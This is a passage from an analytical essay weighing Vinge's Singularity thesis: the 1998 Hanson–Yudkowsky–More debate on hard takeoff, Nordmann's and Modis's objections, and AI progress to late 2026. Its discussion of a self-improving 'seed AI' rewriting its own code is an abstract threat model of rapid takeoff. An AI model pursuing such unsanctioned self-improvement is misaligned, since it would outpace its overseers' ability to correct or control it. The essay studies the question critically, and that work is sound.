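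Human cognitive scientists have human-level intelligence and study how intelligence works, but they haven't made anyone superhuman. More saw no reason why machines at the same level should do better. He didn't think speed would give them much of an advantage, because people can get a similar effect by dividing a problem among many researchers. He thought the missing element was a fundamentally better idea of how intelligence works. Alexander Chislenko similarly wrote that if programmers can model the mind of a small insect today, computers a million times more powerful will give them many very fast insects.

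In one respect, More underestimated speed. A thousand chemists can test a thousand compounds in the time one chemist needs to test one, but a thousand mathematicians can't divide up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. A single mind that thinks a thousand times faster can speed up both kinds of work. The cognitive scientists also couldn't rewrite their own brains, as a machine might be able to do. Still, More was right that extra thinking time is useful only if there is something to find, and a fast mind could search longer for a better idea about intelligence without finding one.

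He found Link 3 more plausible than Hanson did. He thought that once superintelligence existed, building something smarter still should be easier, just as people can work on superhuman intelligence more easily than any animal could work on human intelligence. But he doubted that the first jump would be easy, and thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

More's second doubt was about what superintelligent machines could do once they existed. To change the world drastically, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own slower pace. Buildings, equipment and organisations also take time to change. More observed that businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains began to appear, because companies first had to redesign the way they worked.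 He therefore thought that one superintelligence, or even a few, would not speed up the world economy very much, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

More argued only against a hard takeoff, so a surge might still count as a Singularity in Vinge's sense. If superhuman machines changed human life profoundly over thirty years, both men could claim to have been right.

More thought physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) arrived before the superintelligence. Bostrom, another of the thirteen, expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly by itself. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford was closer to More and argued that any group that raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge answered Benford that it seemed plausible such beings "would soon have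 their own infrastructure", but he did not say how they would build it. If they could build it, most of More's delays would disappear, since a machine with its own factories needs few business partners. In 1998 this was a hope about a technology that nobody had built, so Link 4 still lacked a mechanism.

### Vinge's analogy and Finney's threshold

Vinge did not really answer More's first doubt. Instead, he described a future in which machines never reach human level, perhaps because of what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint", a law by which software improves far more slowly than hardware. On the second doubt, he referred More to a reason he had given in his reply to Bostrom. Bostrom had used "Verticality" to mean the near-vertical rise in progress that a Singularity is supposed to bring.

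Vinge's reason was again his comparison of natural selection, human imagination and machine simulation. He thought it plausible that the machines' extra speed would make progress look vertical to humans.

Hanson replied on 7 September that this merely rephrased a paragraph from the 1993 essay. He thought the real issue was timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that if humanity's descendants survived for another billion years and kept improving their technology, they might well create minds far beyond ours. Vinge was suggesting that this would probably happen within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson wrote that Vinge was reasonable to admit it might go more slowly, but that this admission was no substitute for an analysis.

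To test Vinge's analogy, Hanson restated it as the rule that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, whether brains or computers. He then gave two facts that seemed to contradict it. Progress had accelerated greatly from a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, although brains had not become any faster. Over the past century, computers had become enormously faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much. Even if the rule were true, Vinge would still have to say how much extra progress a given gain in speed would bring.

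The programmer Hal Finney (1998) defended Vinge the same day. He thought Hanson's rule was too simple, since many things affect the rate of progress and powerful computers could still make a difference. He suggested that Vinge probably meant machines would eventually run simulations larger and more detailed than any human mind could manage, as Deep Blue already did in chess by examining billions of positions. Simulation tools would presumably matter little until they passed some threshold. Computing power might still have been too small in 1998 to contribute much, but if it kept growing, it would exceed the total power of human brains within a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow thousands or millions of times over.

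A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose human brains supply 100 units of useful thought and computers supply one, and the computers' contribution doubles every two years. In the first two years the total rises from 101 to 102, or about 1 percent, which is too little for anyone to notice. After fourteen years the computers supply 128 units, and over the next two years the total rises from 228 to 356, or 56 percent. The computers improve at a constant rate throughout, so slow early progress is no evidence that progress will stay slow. This largely answers Hanson's second fact, provided that the computers do the same kind of thinking as people.

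Yudkowsky thought Finney's comparison of total computing power with total brainpower was too abstract. He argued that making computers faster had made little difference because they were not intelligent, but that it would once they were. On this view, the threshold is Link 1, and Hanson's century of faster computers is not evidence of what happens after computers cross it.

Hanson had three answers to Finney. The first was that without a fairly direct relation between processor speed and growth, nobody could tell whether the difference would be large enough for Vinge's scenario. The second was that even if total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its present rate once it dominated the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years. The invented numbers above lead to the same limit, since the total can never grow faster than the computers do.

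This second answer is a large concession. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year takes about twenty years to double. One that doubled every two years would grow about a thousandfold in that time. That is much slower than a transformation within a hundred hours, and Vinge would call it a soft takeoff, but most people would consider it a revolution.

Hanson's third answer addressed Finney's suggestion that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could adopt them, causing a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead while others hung back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited economic growth. This is the same as More's objection to Link 4, which Finney's threshold does not remove.

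The threshold argument has its own weakness. As long as nobody knows where the threshold lies, its defenders can explain any amount of disappointing progress by saying that computers haven't reached it yet. Vinge did give some signs to look for. He wrote that if the Singularity was approaching, the most effective research organisations would no longer have serious shortages of scientists and engineers, and technology would begin to cause lasting unemployment instead of moving jobs between sectors.

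### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

Yudkowsky gave the fullest defence of a runaway. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he called More's doubt about Link 2 the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science that somebody might be able to answer.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that a "human-level" machine would surpass humans, because it would combine human abilities with the speed and accuracy of a computer. A machine with Garry Kasparov's understanding of chess, for example, could also check a million moves in the middle of a thought. It might also perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes. Humans write code without a part of the brain evolved for it, which he compared to doing geometry without a visual cortex. A machine with such a faculty would be far better at programming than the people who built it, and it would need that skill to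 improve itself.

This also gave him an answer to More's point about cognitive scientists. Genes and development, not human intelligence, design human brains, and they work in a completely different way from conscious thought. That people haven't raised their own intelligence is therefore little evidence that a seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for a machine that can read and rewrite its own program, couldn't raise its own.

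Yudkowsky described a self-improving machine's progress in terms of three quantities: computing power, the efficiency of the code, and intelligence. With the same computing power, a gain in intelligence lets the machine write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent. The process takes off if each gain leads to one at least as large, and stalls at what he called a bottleneck if the gains shrink. He expected a bottleneck followed by a sudden jump from somewhere below human intelligence to far above it.

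Yudkowsky acknowledged how uncertain this was. He admitted that almost all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, that this might be because there is a universal bottleneck at that level, and that More could be right. He also acknowledged that the nearest thing to an existing example, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, had stalled. It could improve its rules of thumb by applying them to themselves, but it couldn't program itself to work in new fields.

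Yudkowsky later expressed the difference between his loop and earlier kinds of progress as an equation, y′ = P(y), where y is the machine's intelligence and y′ is the rate at which it rises. The rate of progress therefore depends on the level already reached. In human evolution, by contrast, natural selection improved intelligence without being improved by it in return. Yudkowsky offered the equation only to expose the flaws in other people's analogies, and added that he would bet everything he owned that a real machine would not follow it.

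The equation describes feedback, but it doesn't determine whether there will be an explosion. All three cases of Hanson's engineer fit it. If y starts at 1 and time is measured in days, they are approximately:

- equal difficulty: y′ = y²/1,000, which becomes infinite after about 1,000 days;
- steps that get 1 percent harder: y′ = y/1,000, which is exponential growth;
- steps that get 2 percent harder: y′ = 1/1,000, which is growth in a straight line.

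A runaway with ever shorter doublings requires the right-hand side to rise faster than y, and the existence of a feedback loop gives no reason to think it would. Hanson told Yudkowsky that mentioning feedback was not enough and kept asking why the strongly accelerating version was the realistic one.

Hanson restated his own argument to fit a seed AI. In his version, the machine has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which will either fail or make it 10 percent better. After seven successes it is about twice as capable and can test and carry out an idea in about half the time. But it will sensibly have tried the most promising ideas first. If it now has to test twice as many before finding one that works, its next success will take as long as its first did. Hanson therefore asked why the machine's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder.

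Yudkowsky welcomed this argument. He agreed that ideas would come easily at first and then become scarce, but only while the machine remained at one level of intelligence. If it could reach the next level, it would be able to think of a new list of ideas. He compared the machine to someone climbing a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. If she can't reach the next rung, she hangs there until a human gives her a boost. He argued that human science advances more steadily because it mixes a few geniuses with many ordinary researchers, whereas a single machine, with only one level of ability, would advance in jumps and stops.

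Hanson granted that a smarter machine could add new ideas to its list. But so could many familiar systems that grow, including science and whole economies, and they had rarely grown faster than exponentially. He asked for an argument that a machine would be different. Yudkowsky's ladder does not provide one, because it describes what would happen if the rungs were close enough together without giving any reason to think they are.

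By this point Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what could count as evidence. Hanson had listed ten possible comparisons, from the evolution of the biosphere and the growth of cities to progress in computer hardware, and asked which ones Yudkowsky would accept. Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He wrote that the outcome would depend on concrete facts about minds and machines, and that analogies in favour of the Singularity were as worthless as those against it. If he was right, only his own model of a machine that nobody had built would remain. Hanson would lose most of his evidence, and Vinge would lose his too, because Vinge's case for a fast transition was an analogy with the evolutionary past.

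Hanson argued from experience with AI programs, as well as from human history, that progress comes mainly from many small improvements and that big, easy ones are very rare. Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few breakthroughs among a great many failures. Hanson answered that, if so, someone could write the half-dozen great insights on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts. Yudkowsky listed five, at about a sentence each, and remarked that the essential insight of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. His reply shows that an idea can be both large and hard to learn. But Hanson's point still holds if most of those years are spent learning the many smaller things needed to use the insight.

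Near the end of the discussion Hanson asked why, if so many people expected explosive growth, he could find no coherent published analysis in favour of it. Peter McCluskey (1998), another of the thirteen, doubted that more than half a dozen of the researchers Yudkowsky had in mind expected such growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main opponents, did not settle the matter by email, and took it up again in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in a public debate in 2011.

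### What Vinge was willing to defend

Vinge opened his replies to the thirteen commentators by reducing his position to two claims. The first was that creating superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that such intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither claim includes a runaway or a timescale for the change, so Hanson's objection to Link 3 doesn't apply to them.

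The second claim was a retreat from the 1993 essay, and it largely settled the dispute over unknowability. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand humans, and he was surprised that the commentators attacked this comparison more often than anything else. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and so could understand much about minds more capable than their own. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence's behaviour might be predictable from the values its makers gave it, and Nielsen thought that physics and computer science already set some limits on what it could do. Hanson also worried that the word "unknowable" discouraged people from thinking about the subject. He had already argued about this in July with Dan Clemmensen (1998), who objected that Hanson's predictions relied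 on unsupported assumptions about what a superintelligence would be like and want. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument for the strong version, though his intuition still favoured it, and he defended only the milder one. By 7 September Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally.

Hanson wanted Vinge to flesh out and defend his claims. Failing that, he wanted to establish a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy and that other people could supply the analysis. He thought it hardly mattered what Vinge had in mind, because the Singularity was an event that would or would not happen to the Earth. Hanson, however, had chosen Vinge's version to stop the subject from becoming "all things to all people".

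Vinge answered the list on 16 September. He repeated the two claims and wrote that they left the form of the world after the Singularity entirely open. There might be a hard takeoff, a soft one or none at all. He called it foolish to bet, but he ranked the outcomes by likelihood, without giving reasons for the order. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff" from a large network of small computing devices. The next was no Singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Slower routes, such as human minds amplified by computers, came after that.

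Hanson gave up about half an hour after forwarding this message, writing "O.K. Uncle". He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept and analysis to keep a discussion focused. By "singularity", he concluded, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but that these were not part of Vinge's concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

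Vinge still held his original thesis in 1998. His definition of the Singularity hadn't changed, since he had already written in 1993 that superhumanity was its essence, and he had reduced his position to the two claims before the open discussion began. In the 1993 essay, Vinge had also predicted much faster progress and ever shorter intervals between smarter machines, and suggested that humanity might enter a new era within a month or two, or even a day or two. He left these predictions out of the two claims but didn't withdraw them, and in 1998 he still thought that the fastest version was the most likely.

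The weaker form of the objection succeeds against Vinge's predictions, because he answered a detailed criticism with the same analogy as before. The stronger form, that explosive growth can't happen, fails because Hanson showed only that such growth would be unusual and that nobody had explained it.

Hanson's objections do not undermine the two modest claims, but More's raise a problem for the second. A human mind copied into a computer and run at high speed would satisfy the first claim, since Vinge counted this as a form of superhumanity. But he also wrote on 16 September that such minds "would not become much greater within themselves". If so, it is hard to see why their progress would be qualitatively less understandable than ours, as the second claim requires, and not just faster. Vinge needed strong superhumanity for that, and More had asked why we should expect human-level minds to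 achieve it when they had studied intelligence for so long without success. Yudkowsky attempted an answer, but Vinge never gave one.

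## From faster hardware to thinking machines: Nordmann's objection and Vinge's doubts

On the computer route, Vinge's whole argument depends on Link 1, the step from faster hardware to machines of human-level intelligence. Alfred Nordmann attacked this step in *The Singularity*, a 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The editors gave Vinge the last word in the issue, and he answered Nordmann briefly. By then Vinge had spent ten years working out how his prediction might fail, and he had found a better objection than Nordmann's.

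### Nordmann's grandmother

Nordmann denied that technological progress had sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. In 1924 she was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers improve enormously, and he thought the birth-control pill had mattered just as much. But he thought the moon landings had led to little, and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

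He also discussed the well-known graph on which productivity grows slowly for millennia and then rises sharply after about 1750. He attributed the rise to capitalism, which began to spread at that time, and argued that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same thing as technological progress. Quiggin had made a similar observation about uneven progress three years earlier. Writing as John Q (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, he reported that Kurzweil's new book had taken six weeks to reach him from its American publisher, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes.

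This is awkward for anyone who believes, as Kurzweil does, that technology as a whole is accelerating. The question is also hard to settle, because people can weigh inventions however they like. A reader who signed as TomC set out to agree with Nordmann, listed everything that had changed daily life since about 1957, from container shipping to heart pacemakers, and ended up disagreeing. TomC also saw why the question hardly matters to Vinge. Link 1 requires enough processing power to produce a thinking machine and a way of using that power, and neither would be harder to achieve if every technology except computing had stood still since 1956.

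Nordmann's complaint about extrapolation is more serious. He accepted that Moore's law had predicted the development of chips remarkably well, and he attributed this to the semiconductor industry, which had adopted the law as a road map and spent vast sums on keeping to it. That explanation covers only chips, but enthusiasts, he wrote, applied the same curve to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the science of the mind.

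One of Nordmann's examples was the "lab on a chip", a small device that measures many substances in a single drop of blood. Visionaries expected it to transform diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and that nobody could do much with many more without great advances in fields such as physiology and pathology. The same reasoning applies to Link 1, because a faster computer performs more operations, but somebody still has to find out which operations amount to thinking.

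### A forecast for 2020

Nordmann's other example was a forecast about brain-machine interfaces. In 2002, people could use one to send a computer 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts argued that if this rate of progress continued, communication between brain and computer would be as fast as speech by 2020.

The date doesn't follow from the two measurements, which fit either exponential or linear growth. If the rate multiplies by twenty every four years, it reaches about 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 7,000 bits a minute, at eight bits to a letter, so the exponential curve would have passed it around 2013. A straight line through the same two points reaches only 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about four words.

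Nordmann objected that the curve left out the real obstacle, the great concentration people needed to send each bit. He thought scientists would have to know a lot more about how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain to make the method less tedious than speech.

Engineers have since overcome the obstacle for a few patients. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He had used his implant every day for two years without researchers present and worked full time with its help. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November, researchers at the same university translated a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into a voice, with a delay of ten milliseconds. After a reanalysis, listeners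 could make out 94 percent of the words. A trained singer silenced by the disease sang a scale. Outside experts still wanted tests in real time and a fully implanted device. The company Paradromics (2026) had announced in September that the first user of its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

The forecast therefore came roughly true, several years late. The voice follows the attempt to speak by ten milliseconds, and the user no longer has to spell out a message bit by bit. Nordmann was right that the curve gave no reason to expect this, but wrong that it would require working out how thoughts correspond to brain processes. Engineers managed without that knowledge by recording the signals that accompany attempts to speak and training computer programs to match them with words and sounds.

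The success does little to support Vinge's route through human-computer interfaces. A 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation had raised the prospect of brain communication faster than speech, whereas these devices restore an ability the patients had lost. But the method, training a program on examples of something nobody can fully explain, turned out to be very important for Link 1.

### The S-curve objection

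The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes a stricter version of the complaint about extrapolation. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential curve in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes him as the closest thing the sceptics have to a protagonist, and adds that his early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's best-known book.

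The standard S-curve is the logistic function, in which the rate of growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left. A few rabbits in a fenced field have few young. When the field is full, there is no grass for more. The population grows fastest when it is halfway to its limit. The formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time of the midpoint and α sets how steeply the curve rises. Long before t₀, it is almost identical to an exponential.

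In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tried to estimate how much more a trend can grow once it begins to look explosive. An S-curve is clearly below the matching exponential by the time it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. He also held that growth cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size, and compared it at that stage to a young seedling that a rabbit can still eat. From this and a few historical cases, he concluded that an explosive-looking trend can grow at most about fourteenfold more, which he did not find alarming.

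In 2012 Modis forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would grow at most another eightfold, reaching its ceiling in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. That is one doubling about every three years instead of every two, so Modis was right that growth would slow, but he set the ceiling too low. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent within ten years, though he allowed for more growth later. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online.

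A simple case shows why such ceilings are hard to estimate. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every period, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. After three periods they stand at 7.5 and 7.9, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After seven, they stand at 56 and 114. An observer can tell the two apart only once the growth of the lower one has begun to slow.

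Modis has applied the same method to the whole of history by listing turning points, such as the domestication of fire and the printing press, and measuring the gaps between them. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) used a logistic curve for 27 such milestones. The curve was 50.1 percent complete in 1990, so change should soon have begun to slow. The paper put the next milestone around 2033 and suggested it might be AI. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) dated the emergence of AI to 2023, ten years earlier than that, and fitted a new curve that put the next comparable milestone around 2050. The exponential alternative did worse because, as he had pointed out in 2012, it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

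For Vinge, the important question is whether the hardware curve flattens before or after computers match the brain. The sceptical science writer John Horgan roughly estimated in IEEE Spectrum that the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, based on a quadrillion connections between neurons, each handling ten signals a second. A Japanese supercomputer reached that speed in 2011, and an American one was a hundred times faster by 2022. Some neuroscientists think the brain does far more computing than Horgan estimated. But if his figure is roughly right, the S-curve flattened too late to block Link 1, and any remaining obstacle had to be in the software.

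Alexander Chislenko had made that point in 1998, using the example of very fast insects. He thought that anything smarter would require new design methods, which either slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve automatically.

### Vinge's reply to Nordmann

In IEEE Spectrum, Vinge conceded the general point, agreeing that people who use trends to make outright forecasts are asking for embarrassment. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, had already advised an audience of programmers not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each.

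Vinge still thought two trends made a Singularity at least possible. One was life's tendency towards greater complexity, which humans had recently extended by building tools that help them think. The other was the improvement of hardware, which he called an enabling trend. He expected it to continue as long as programmers found good uses for faster machines, because buyers would then keep paying for the next generation. He thus explained the curve much as Nordmann did, by what the industry spends and why.

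Vinge also borrowed an image from Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do were once a continent, and rising water had reduced them to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. This image frames the problem better than a graph of processing speed, since people can check which tasks machines have learned, but it doesn't explain why machines keep learning more of them. Vinge admitted that if computation was the wrong way to think about the brain, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested, that might prevent the Singularity.

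After the exchange, Nordmann's objection therefore still held in its weaker form, that nobody had stated a mechanism. He did not show that no mechanism could exist, and Vinge had thought harder about that question than he had.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his 1998 reply to Max More, Vinge asked readers to imagine that it is 2050, that no thinking machine has ever appeared, and that they must write an essay on why this was obvious all along. He suggested "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that a software system's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness (its speed, bandwidth and memory). He did not claim that this was true, and he called his wording a bungle because he had no measure for the effectiveness of software.

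A logarithm to base ten counts factors of ten. If a tenfold gain in hardware adds one unit of effectiveness, a thousandfold gain adds three and a millionfold gain adds six. If a program scores 10 on today's computers, the best possible program on computers a million times more powerful would score 16.

Each unit also costs far more than the last. The first takes a buyer from 1 machine to 10, and the sixth from 100,000 to a million, so the sixth requires 100,000 times as much additional hardware for the same gain.

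Vinge thought the cause would be the difficulty of coordinating large systems, in which small faults multiply until the whole is "nibbled to death by rats". A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Faster hardware can run the larger program, but it doesn't help anyone understand those interactions. In a 2005 review, Quiggin made the related suggestion that most problems might eventually become like weather forecasting, where each improvement of the same size requires multiplying computing power again.

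This objection is much stronger than Nordmann's. Vinge assumed all the progress that the hardware trend could deliver and still described a world without thinking machines. He also took this failure seriously as a prediction, ranking it second among possible outcomes in 1998, ahead of several of his own routes to the Singularity.

But Murphy's Counterpoint would not by itself stop progress. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, it improves tenfold about every five years and a millionfold in thirty, so software would still gain one unit about every five years as long as hardware kept improving at that rate. Software progress would stop only if people stopped paying for hardware.

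### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explained why manufacturers might give up on improving hardware. In this scenario, projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers have no good use for faster machines and stop buying them. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would have allowed it to continue. Without better computers, research on new materials also stagnates, which makes better computers even harder to build. Vinge called the result the Age of Failed Dreams. He imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was.

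This scenario has a more complete causal chain than the one the 1993 essay gives for success. Each step produces the next, and an observer can look for any of them. The novelist Bruce Sterling thought the age had already arrived. In the Long Now Foundation's account of his talk, *The Singularity* (Sterling, 2004), he quotes Vinge's phrase "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" and calls it a great description of the present.

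Vinge supplied the symptoms so that people could check for them. Most are missing in late 2026:

| Symptom in Vinge's 2007 list | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software remains the province of software engineering | Largely absent: AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies |
| Projects that exploit faster hardware fail ever more spectacularly | Absent in AI, which uses the most new hardware |
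| Some projects fail so badly that no money can hide it | Weak evidence, since Vinge expected some disasters on either path |
| Large, fully automatic systems fail spectacularly | Hard to score: humans still direct air traffic, his own example |
| Demand for better hardware falls | Absent |
| Materials research stagnates for lack of new computers | Its supposed cause is absent |
| Simple, regular hardware keeps improving longest | Present |
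| Huge databases exist without software to exploit them | Present in 2007, largely gone now |
| Strong AI and nanotechnology remain out of reach | Half present: nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler |

The demand for hardware is the most important test, because the whole chain depends on it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, had described this symptom more exactly as hardware demand that fails to keep up with Moore's law. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is more than twice as fast as Moore's law.

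The symptom about simple hardware did appear, but it turned out to be harmless. Vinge had expected memory and signal-processing circuits, which repeat the same small design many times, to keep improving after other chips levelled off. Ordinary processors did stop getting much faster clocks in the mid-2000s, but the chips that train AI systems consist largely of the kind of repetitive circuits he expected to keep improving, with thousands of identical arithmetic units and a great deal of memory.

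Similarly, in 2007 companies held vast databases of text and pictures that no program could properly use. A few years later, researchers began training programs on them.

### Software that people train

Vinge had also listed a sign that his more hopeful prediction was coming true. He wrote in 1998 that he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if people kept building systems by deterministic engineering. But if non-deterministic, biological methods began to produce the desired performance on very powerful hardware, he thought the world was probably headed for the Singularity. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal, or at least biological, terms.

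A neural network fits this description well. It consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection between them has a number that sets its strength. The numbers start out random. During training, the computer gives the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and compares its output with the right answer. It then changes every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many of these corrections, the network can recognise cats in new photographs. Programmers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules for recognising a cat. Researchers who want to know those rules have to study the trained network, much as a biologist studies an animal.

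The network starts from random numbers and is usually trained on its examples in random order, so two training runs produce different networks. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Vinge's words fit the general approach better than the details, because a developer who fixes all the random choices can in principle get the same results each time, and the procedure for correcting errors is probably not how brains learn.

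The approach also at least partly avoids the problem behind Murphy's Counterpoint. Programmers who had to set a network's billions of connections by hand could never keep track of how the connections affect one another. Training adjusts all of them together, and people only have to specify what counts as a better result.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge named neural networks among the biological models and listed training and teaching among the things programming might become. He knew that people had been trying such methods for a long time, but thought the hardware "may be up to the promise" at last. He expected the new software to suit large projects whose customers could not specify what they wanted but were sure they would recognise it. He also expected it to waste far more computing power than even the worst programmers of 2005 did. Large language models are an example, since one may perform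 hundreds of billions of multiplications to add two small numbers.

His timing was good. Ten to fifteen years after 1998 meant 2008 to 2013, and in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Its makers had trained it on two graphics cards sold for video games.

### What machines can do in late 2026

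Mathematics is the clearest case. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. People also badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematical problems. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalled predicting that models would score 32 percent by the end of the year, a more optimistic forecast than most, but they reached 94 percent by September.

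ARC-AGI-3 tests an ability other than mathematics, which a sceptic could say suits computers unusually well. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched the test in March with *ARC-AGI-3*, humans could solve every world, while the best models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to the model, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

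Brooks proposed a more modest standard in IEEE Spectrum. He thought a truly general AI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that getting there might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, machines have far surpassed the four-year-old in language but are less advanced at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra again, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

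Link 1 has therefore held for a large part of intellectual work, and in some of it machines have gone well past the human level. Faster computers have clearly produced more than the equivalent of very fast insects. But machines have not matched people at everything, and "human-level" now looks less like a single point that a machine reaches than it did in 1993.

### Whether hardware was the cause

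The success of Link 1 doesn't show that Vinge had explained it. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same amount of computing, has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan said that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure.

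*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same result needs about a sixth as much computing each year. If that rate held for five years, the total gain would be nearly 8,000-fold, while hardware that doubled every eighteen months would improve about tenfold. Someone who tracked only Vinge's hardware curve would therefore miss most of the progress.

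Hardware still contributed a good deal indirectly. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because people discover better methods largely by trying them out, which requires computers. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but nobody could train a large one until the hardware was cheap enough. So there is a causal link between faster hardware and thinking machines through experiments. Cheap computing lets researchers test many training methods, and the few that work make far better use of the next computer.

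The prediction in Vinge's 1993 essay was largely right on Link 1. As he expected, success came only after much experimentation and, if Horgan's estimate is close, after hardware had overtaken the brain. But the essay gave no reason why any of the experiments should work. The reason turned out to be that a machine can learn from examples what its makers cannot write down. Vinge described that possibility in 1998 and 2005, but only in outline and as something to watch for.

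Vinge also did not foresee everything about the path toward thinking machines. In 1998 he thought the most likely outcome was a sudden takeoff from a vast network of small devices, but the machines that now prove theorems run in enormous data centres.

Murphy's Counterpoint may have been partly correct. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that each tenfold increase in training computation reduced a model's prediction error by about 11 percent, so a millionfold increase would only halve it. That is close to what Vinge feared, a fixed improvement for every factor of ten. Stagnation did not follow, because small improvements in prediction brought abilities people would pay for, such as writing working code. Their money bought more hardware and more research into better methods, so demand for faster machines has so far grown instead of collapsing as it would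 in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, where software disappoints.

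## Chalmers's philosophical version and Thorstad's objections

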